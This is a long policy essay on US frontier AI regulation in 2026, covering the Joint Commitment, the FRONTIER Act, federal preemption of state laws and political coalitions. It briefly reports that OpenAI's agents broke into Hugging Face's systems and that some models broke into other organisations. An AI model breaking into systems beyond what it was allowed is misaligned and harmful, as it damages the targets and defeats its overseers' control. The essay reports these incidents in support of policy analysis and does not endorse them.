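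Stout thinks that security will depend on defensive AI spreading to companies, towns and individuals, and he worries that a few licensed verifiers would slow this down. He has some support from the case of Hugging Face, which restrictions stopped from using leading American models to analyse the attack on it. But certifying a frontier developer needn't prevent a hospital from buying defensive software unless the process delays or weakens the models the software relies on. Nor will everyone who gets the tools necessarily use them well. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed.

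### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments prepare to regulate AI but put off most binding limits. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a technology with such military value will eventually need some government oversight. They also assume that a government needs years to hire experts and learn to handle secret information. If so, officials who wait for clear evidence of danger will be unprepared when it arrives.

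Winter and Bullock think that even good free-market instincts tend to rest on an unstated doubt about how powerful AI will become. Few people would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, whatever they think about the regulation of power stations. But Winter and Bullock reject an approval system like the one for medicines, because governments have usually been bad at predicting technology. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping, but personal computers soon made it almost irrelevant.

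Their proposals include confidential reports to the government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and higher pay for technical staff. They would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, because a single number fixed in statute could become useless. Reporting could take little work. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and later officials abandoned, about five companies would each have emailed the government once every few months. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the AI companies objected to the basic idea.

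Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the essay calls for "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". The authors argue that a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure many times over, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. This is too quick, as Pascal's mugging shows, because a 5% chance of reducing the danger by a trivial amount may not be worth much. Their case for cheap reporting doesn't need this argument, and many libertarians would accept the reports but still refuse to approve unlimited spending.

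Libertarians may also worry that an agency with more staff and information will look for reasons to use its powers. Winter and Bullock admit this is possible, and want elected politicians to supervise the agency closely. They also decided against proposing broader emergency powers, because the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how officials could abuse them. Instead, they suggest that governments use only AI systems built to refuse illegal orders. That wouldn't help much when an order was harmful but legal, or when judges disagreed about the law, as they did in the Anthropic dispute.

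The proposal does not say how bad the evidence must be before limits should replace preparation. Salib's puzzle could return at that point, with the same people agreeing that the moment will come but denying that it has. One partial answer in the essay is a conditional rule, which legislators write in advance and which takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Sceptics would then have to argue about the trigger before anyone knew which company it would affect.

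### Self-regulation

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary safety agreement. As Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) explains, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
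- an internal team that checks whether the safeguards work;
- outside auditors;
- an independent committee of the board that hears about problems and how the company has fixed them.

The agreement carries no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the audit results. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding." Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the agreement as a start.

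Libertarians might welcome rules that companies write for themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways, but he thinks it leaves important questions about frontier AI unanswered. His approval shows that a Cato writer can support audits and board oversight when no statute requires them. His reservations are reasonable because a president who oversees a voluntary pledge can still privately pressure the companies that signed it.

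Though voluntary, the pledge has some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one could face legal action. But the commission couldn't use that power against a company that kept its promise, received an alarming audit and released the model anyway.

Some developers want a more formal arrangement. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). By September their companies were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had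 suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most American stockbroking firms to join it, so it isn't voluntary in the way the Joint Commitment is. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business, and a government agency approves its rules. An AI body with similar powers would need a similar law, and a developer that lost its membership would in effect lose its licence.

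### A model that can help make a pathogen

Suppose a company is about to release a model when its own testers find that it can guide a moderately skilled biologist through making a dangerous virus. Under any of these designs, a careful company would hold the model back or add safeguards. The differences between the designs matter most if the company's managers are tempted to release it anyway.

| Design | Who outside the testing team learns of the danger | Who can stop the release | Cost to a harmless developer |
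|---|---|---|---|
| Full IVO design | The verifier, if the developer wants a certificate | The developer's managers; the verifier can only refuse a certificate | Fees, delay and repeated checks |
| SB 813 as signed | An auditor, if the developer hires one | The developer's managers | Nothing, if it hires nobody |
| Radical optionality | A government agency | The developer's managers, unless officials use existing powers | Short, regular reports |
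| Joint Commitment | Outside auditors and a board committee | The developer's managers and board | Audits and internal staff |
| Stout's access controls | Nobody, unless another rule requires a report | The provider decides who can use the capability | Testing, and identity checks on some customers |

California's SB 53 already sets a minimum level of oversight for the companies it covers. A large developer's published framework must include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. But the law mostly requires reporting only when harm has occurred, so a company probably wouldn't have to report a bad test result. If the company had promised in its framework not to release a model with that result and released it anyway, the attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

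SB 813 adds little to this. The annual report that an IVO sends to the state describes its methods and independence, so it needn't mention the model. In the full IVO design, a company that is refused a certificate loses its legal protection, which may be worth billions. That would deter many developers, but one that expected to earn more from the release could still go ahead. The government could close this gap by forbidding uncertified releases, but certification would then be a licence, which the design was meant to avoid.

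Under radical optionality, officials would at least know about the result. A federal whistleblower law that Winter and Bullock support would also let any employee report a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law. SB 53 protects only staff whose work involves catastrophic risks, so an engineer who came across the result by accident might not be covered. But nothing on the essay's list would give officials a new power to stop the release. They would probably resort to export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June.

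The Joint Commitment should bring the test result to the independent directors, who would then find it harder to claim they hadn't been told. They may be braver than the managers, but they answer to the same shareholders. A developer that signs has to pay for audits even if its models are harmless, while a small company that hasn't signed pays nothing and has no committee examining its work.

Stout's controls fit this case best if the company keeps the model on its own computers. The company could then refuse detailed virology questions from the public but answer them for a vaccine laboratory that had proved its identity. Most customers would notice no difference. But someone must first test the whole model to find out which capabilities need controls, so his approach still requires some of the evaluation he criticises. It also fails if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can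 then run the model without proving their identity.

Ball would also rely on defences outside the company. In government he worked on rules under which firms that make DNA to order are meant to check customers and look for dangerous sequences. He admits that a buyer can evade a rule that covers pieces of 50 or more DNA letters by ordering pieces of 49 from several firms and joining them. Intelligence agencies and systems that detect new outbreaks might catch what the DNA firms miss. If three such defences each stopped 95% of attackers independently, one attacker in 8,000 would succeed. In practice an attacker clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the others, and outbreak detection works only after people are infected.

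A conditional rule could fill the gap that all these designs leave. Congress could provide that if an agreed test shows a model can help make a pathogen, the developer may not release it until its safeguards have withstood a second test. A developer whose model lacked that ability would pay for only the first test and could then release it. The rule would need to require testing and define who does it, since a company might otherwise skip it or choose questions that favoured its model. Stout could accept much of this because it targets one capability, and Ball because it addresses the kind of danger he thinks governments exist to handle. They would still have to agree on how much help counts as dangerous.

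## The fight over federal preemption of state laws

If Congress passed a rule on models that can help make a pathogen, it would also have to decide what happens to the rules that California and New York already have. Federal law outranks state law under the Constitution, so Congress can override the states on subjects it has the power to regulate, which is called preemption. A federal law can be a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from demanding more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher minimum wage.

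The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Suppose Illinois required reports within 24 hours. If the federal law were a floor, developers would have to meet the Illinois deadline there, and California's slower one would make no difference. If it were a ceiling, 72 hours would be the rule everywhere. But if Illinois required faster reports and counted fewer events as incidents, a judge might have to decide whether its law was stricter than the federal one.

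Congress can also override state rules without adding any of its own. LawAI gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Congress was removing its own controls on fares and didn't want the states to bring them back.

### Fifty legislatures or one

Some opponents of regulation worry more about fifty state legislatures than about Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure rests on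 the group's own assumptions.

Cato's writers mostly favor preemption. Kevin Frazier wrote in a Cato Institute statement that the country's AI hopes would "drown in red tape" if states kept regulating out of fear. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute admits that the preemption language before Congress may not be perfect but thinks fragmented state rules would be far worse. Barkley also treats the united opposition of state officials as proof that preemption is needed. This argument is weak because state officials would oppose losing power whether or not they had used it well.

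Other conservatives want to leave states free to regulate AI. Representative Chip Roy of Texas rejected federal preemption outright, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A believer in small government has good reasons for this view, since people can escape a bad state law by moving to another state, whereas a bad federal law affects everyone and may last for decades.

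But this reasoning works poorly for rules about how companies train AI models. Lawfare compares them with California's rules on pork, which changed how farmers around the country kept pigs because the Californian market was so large. Farmers could at least raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but an AI developer can't easily divide a training run that way, so one state's training rules tend to apply everywhere in practice. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would gain little if it still wanted Californian customers.

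Catastrophic risk strengthens the case for a national rule, because an engineered virus won't stop at a state border and a weak law in one state could endanger all the others. A libertarian who accepts the danger therefore has a principled reason to want the federal government to handle it alone. Safety advocates can offer to give up state laws on catastrophic risk if Congress passes a strong enough law to replace them.

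### California in 2024

The argument that catastrophe is a national matter was already part of the fight over California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. It was meant to prevent mass casualties and disasters causing at least $500 million in damage, half the figure SB 53 later used.

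Support for the bill didn't follow party lines. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and so did Elon Musk, who owned an AI company and usually attacks regulation. After legislators amended it, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Marc Andreessen's investment firm opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should lead on regulating frontier models because they affect national security. But Congress wasn't close to passing a law on frontier models, so in practice this was an argument for having no binding rule.

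Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was being used in risky settings.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer had proposed a similar pause the year before, to give Congress time to work out a national policy. The House bill included no such policy, so safety advocates would have lost most state AI laws for a decade without getting federal rules in return.

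LawAI considers the moratorium unprecedented in substance and scope. It doesn't object to deregulatory preemption in itself, but it compares deciding in advance who should govern a new technology to choosing the furniture for an office building before anyone has drawn the plans. The Airline Deregulation Act, by contrast, applied to an industry that Congress had regulated for forty years and understood fairly well.

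A group of conservatives helped defeat the moratorium. Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future* describes how a couple of dozen people who worked on conservative AI policy organised through a Signal chat. They were mainly worried about families, workers and communities rather than engineered viruses. Many of the laws they wanted, such as age limits on AI companions, were moving through state legislatures, and the moratorium would have blocked them. Safety advocates and many Democrats also opposed it, for their own reasons.

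Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate, but then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

The Signal group later adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection". Littlejohn explains this to mean that Congress could override state laws only if it passed robust protections of its own. He rejects the choice between libertarianism and hostility to technology, and compares good regulation to engineers channeling a river instead of stopping it. This coalition also set conditions for accepting preemption, but they concerned child safety and jobs, so a federal law about catastrophe alone wouldn't satisfy it.

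### What a president can do without Congress

In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

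An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress hadn't passed a statute on frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission tried a different approach in July 2026, asking for comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides measures like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

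The task force still got results. Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. That same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, which Jung counts as the task force's first win. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement law on May 14, before any court had ruled on the original law's validity. Other legislatures may reasonably conclude that a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law even without a ruling.

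Colorado's original law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems, not with catastrophe. Musk could therefore support SB 1047 in 2024 and have his company attack Colorado's law in 2026 without contradicting himself. Dean Ball would distinguish between the two kinds of law in much the same way. The administration did not make this distinction when it turned to Utah.

### Utah's Republican bill

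Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill much like California's SB 53, with nearly the same computation and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue.

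A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Legislators can usually amend a bad clause, so "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to a state regulating frontier models at all.

Republican voters in Utah didn't seem to mind. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters may have had other reasons for preferring him.

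Fiefia nevertheless accepts part of the case for preemption. At a December 1 debate, he said that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should remain responsible for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also plans to reintroduce his bill, most of which covers matters he would leave to Washington. These positions are consistent only while Congress has done nothing, and he gives that inaction as his reason for acting.

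### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt to trade preemption for federal safety rules was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published on June 4, 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate how models are used. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this preemption was narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

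Safety groups still opposed it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override of state law a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws. Their fear was realistic because development and use are hard to separate. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company could argue that the law regulated development because complying required retraining its model.

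In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Cato's Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft as a sign that Congress was taking up its constitutional role, but did not assess its details. She would let people use a general-purpose technology freely and address only specific problems, such as cybersecurity. LawAI considered Obernolte and Trahan's framework the best federal one so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

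On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, joined them. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin cited the break-in as the kind of incident that shouldn't stay private. The bill borrows California's casualty and damage figures and sets three levels of duties, each adding to the one before.

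| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
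| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The spending tests resemble the company-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. They cover a heavily funded laboratory sooner than California's $500 million revenue test does, though a laboratory with no products on sale would still be exempt from the fuller duties. Each violation of the reporting and framework rules could cost up to $1 million a day, so one that lasted a month could cost $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

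A verifier would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a model worth $100 billion to society could pass with a 1% chance of enabling an attack that causes $5 trillion in damage, since the expected loss would be $50 billion. A libertarian who thinks that strangers have a right not to be endangered should reject that trade-off, though an economist might accept it.

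Libertarians who prefer liability to regulation have another reason to object to *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model would owe nothing. The protection would probably attract more verifiers, but it removes one of their best reasons to be careful.

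The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk without a judge's prior approval, which Anthropic's AEGIS draft would require. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

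This is close to what Ball and Cowen want. The bill might not have prevented the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which lasted 19 days, short enough for a single provisional order. But the secretary would have had to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

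### The ceiling and its critics

In exchange for these duties, the July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the summary from Trahan's office named three existing laws as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

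ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the changes since June but pointed out that the override of state laws had become permanent and would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support the complaint about timing. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if officials met every deadline, the main new protection could arrive about eighteen months after the state laws were overridden. ARI also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

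Safety groups were open to a federal law. In August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune (2026) that Congress needed to settle who is responsible for overseeing the most advanced systems. But the groups thought they were being asked to give up too much in exchange.

The industry wasn't enthusiastic either. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. At the December debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption wasn't an end in itself and that companies wanted one consistent standard. The July bill would have given them one only for catastrophic risk. Connecticut's broad AI law, which CCIA had asked the governor to veto, would have remained largely intact.

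On November 19 Trahan published an outline that made the federal bill a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so it would override only state laws that protect people less. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She hadn't published the full text by the end of November.

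### Rival bills

Senators have proposed several alternatives. By late 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were promoting a bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation before release. In July 2026, Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would also set up testing before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

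Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped kill the 2025 moratorium, wrote a long draft of her own that included a preemption section (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn). The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market group, reported that two libertarian groups, Cato and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, both considered it heavy-handed. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Preemption alone evidently doesn't satisfy libertarians if they dislike the federal law that replaces the state laws.

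Cruz's framework appeals to them more. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* praises its narrow measures against scams and impersonation, though the group worries about how much regulation even a section on "nefarious uses" might invite. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework for frontier AI in autumn 2026. Cato's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) responded that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute".

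Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous AI system be slowed or stopped. Lieu is a California Democrat, and the bill has a Republican co-sponsor. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in such a test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing and audits that would set a federal floor.

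By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on that bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Whether the bargain has held

Obernolte and Trahan kept their bargain for about four months, but most of the people it was meant to satisfy never accepted it. One reason is that a law on catastrophic risk doesn't override the state laws that the industry most needs overridden. The July summary named three state laws as targets, and two of them, California's and New York's, already nearly match each other. Most of the 131 AI laws that CCIA counted in 2025 deal with other matters. A libertarian can cite the danger of an engineered virus to justify federal regulation of frontier models, but not to justify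 stopping Colorado from regulating hiring software. That takes a separate argument about the cost of doing business in fifty states.

Safety advocates have also become less willing to accept preemption. In December 2025 Lieu said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard. By November 2026 he was refusing any bill that would stop states from going beyond the federal standard. With Democrats about to control both chambers, he and Trahan have less reason to give up state laws to win Republican votes in the House.

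But a floor gives companies very little, because a developer that operates nationwide would have to meet both the federal rule and the strictest state rule on each subject. Removing weaker state laws would hardly help, since a company that met the federal standard would usually satisfy them anyway. Obernolte's hesitation is therefore understandable. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies one standard in practice, at least until a state wrote a stricter law.

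President Trump can also veto the result. Based on the majorities that Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto as an opening for light-touch rules. He may be right, but if opponents of regulation use the veto to block a federal law, every state remains free to act, which is a poor result for a libertarian whose main fear is a patchwork of state laws.

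Trahan's bill may still give libertarians a reason to support it. If the new text keeps the July version's limits on federal emergency orders, it would protect against another abrupt suspension like the one in June, even though state laws would survive. Libertarians would have to decide whether they fear California's government or the Commerce Department more. Meanwhile, the states can keep legislating. Each stricter law they pass, perhaps including Fiefia's in 2027, would raise the standard Congress has to match before safety advocates agree to a federal ceiling.

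## Alliances with opponents of technology, and the 2026 elections

Many of the people who might help safety advocates pass a federal law want less technology in general. Austin Baurichter helps run Conserve Ohio, a group that wants to ban large data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026), he says that nobody anywhere in the world should ever move another shovelful of dirt for one, and that he would gladly give up part of his internet connection to protect his drinking water. Safety advocates who want more nuclear power and faster cures share an opponent with him, but little else.

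People who worry about electricity bills, jobs, children or faith far outnumber those who worry mainly about engineered viruses or uncontrolled AI. An alliance with them would give safety advocates votes, local organisers and supporters in both parties. The other groups would gain money and the help of famous scientists willing to tell legislators that AI companies need rules.

Each side also gives something up. Safety advocates may have to keep quiet about rules they think will hold back useful technology, and they may lose the trust of libertarians who might have accepted a narrow law. Their partners may use their influence to pass a law about biological weapons that doesn't lower electricity bills, and politicians may then tell them that Congress has dealt with AI.

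### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most ambitious attempt at a broad alliance is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published on March 4. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that the coalition's members wrote it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Hardin works for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, which helped coordinate the project.

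The signers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed, as did safety groups such as Encode, ControlAI and Pause AI. Individual signers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

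Several of the principles deal with catastrophe. The signers would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. They want off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help. Developers would need an independent review before starting work on a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties.

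Most of the other principles have little to do with catastrophe. Chatbot makers would have to test whether their products increase suicidal thoughts, much as drug companies test medicines. AI systems would not be allowed to become legal persons, cause addiction or replace family, friendship and faith. A libertarian could accept the principles on free speech, privacy and government bailouts, but probably not the one that requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work, because a similar rule could have let farm labourers block the tractor.

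The declaration is still a gain for safety advocates. The coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws agreed only on what it opposed, whereas a teachers' union has now endorsed a conditional ban on superintelligence. The signers also do not reject technology in general. In the preamble, they look forward to "unprecedented health and prosperity", and Dawn reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the launch of AI's "incredible opportunities".

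Its supporters also cite public opinion. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But respondents only had to choose between opposing statements, so the poll can't show how many would pay higher prices, wait longer for a cure or vote for a worse candidate to get the ban.

The signers could agree on so much partly because they left the hardest decisions for later. Nobody has settled who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus, or what level of risk would count as safe. The Project Liberty Institute said when it signed that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before becoming policy. The declaration doesn't mention data centres or energy, although these were the AI issues that voters could most easily see.

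### Leicht's case for a compromise

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks safety advocates should look for allies among people who like technology. In his 2025 essay "The Devil You Know", he urged them to make peace with the "tech right", the technology-friendly part of Trump's coalition, whose best-known member was David Sacks.

Leicht argued that the tech right was weak because it gave Trump expertise, business connections and money, but few voters. It therefore had most influence over issues that the public ignored. As AI began to affect jobs, children and electricity prices, other Republicans would want to control it. Leicht expected that if safety advocates helped to push the tech right out, populists who understood the technology poorly would take over. They would probably restrict AI exports and pass labour rules that hurt workers in the long run, and developers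 would do more of their most dangerous work in secret.

He also saw an advantage in Republican disagreement. While the White House favoured AI and many Republicans in Congress distrusted it, outsiders could work with one group to stop the other. A populist White House would agree with those members of Congress and need outsiders less.

Leicht argued that Sacks attacked safety advocates more than he attacked stronger opponents of technology because attacking safety advocates offended nobody he needed. Several powerful Republican senators care about jobs and child safety, Leicht reasoned, but none is an effective altruist.

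In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht proposed federal safety rules for frontier AI in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Safety advocates would also pass up chances to damage the tech right, and the tech right would stop spending its political money against them.

Leicht (2026), in *Seductive Salience*, warned more generally that once popular campaigns get enough voters to care about AI, policy will depend on how those voters feel about prices, unemployment and big business, and much less on whether a particular rule works. Public anger is useful for stopping things, since people can join in for completely different reasons. It is much less useful for writing a frontier safety law, where a badly designed rule may be worse than none.

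Leicht's example was an AI bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He thought they would have turned against AI companies anyway, because they already saw powerful corporations as a threat. Safety advocates had supplied some of the language, but he considered the policy unsound and thought it had almost no chance of passing.

Sanders's later bill to ban superintelligence, written with Representative Greg Casar, partly supports this worry about precision. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a safety agency. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had already got into Hugging Face's systems. The ban might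 therefore cover models already on sale or no system yet built, depending on how officials combined the criteria.

Allies may also want something different from safety. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier (2026) calls the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society. He wants to tax AI computation and develop AI under public control. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, he dismisses the safety arguments of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's political allies as mostly marketing, and wants campaigns to spend less time on superintelligence. He and a safety advocate could sign the same petition against an AI company, but public ownership would not make a model any less able to help a terrorist make a virus.

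Supporters of a broad alliance can reply to Leicht, with good reason, that a deal is only useful if the partner can deliver it, and by his own account the tech right had few voters and little power over Congress. The terms on offer also seemed to be improving for safety advocates by November 2026, when Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her bill to let states go further than the federal government. But she hadn't finished revising it, so safety advocates still had no law.

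Leicht accepts that if companies refuse every compromise, their critics have good reason to stir up the public. He hopes the threat of angry voters will persuade companies to settle early. But companies will ignore that threat if they believe safety advocates will never join a popular campaign. The quiet deal he wants therefore depends partly on other people continuing to organise public campaigns.

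He is also uneasy about keeping voters out of the discussion, even for a few years. He answers that elected representatives may work out a policy first and let the public judge the results at the next election. That seems reasonable for a rule about incident reports, but less convincing for a decision that might expose voters to an irreversible catastrophe, because they might not get the chance to judge it.

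Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a person thinks disaster is. Leicht says popular campaigns make policy more volatile, which is bad if careful officials would otherwise do fairly well. Someone who expects the present course to end in extinction has much less to lose from volatility and may sensibly prefer it.

### Data centres as the hard case

Opposition to data centres tests these arguments because it is popular and might slow AI. Platformer (2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear power station. Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

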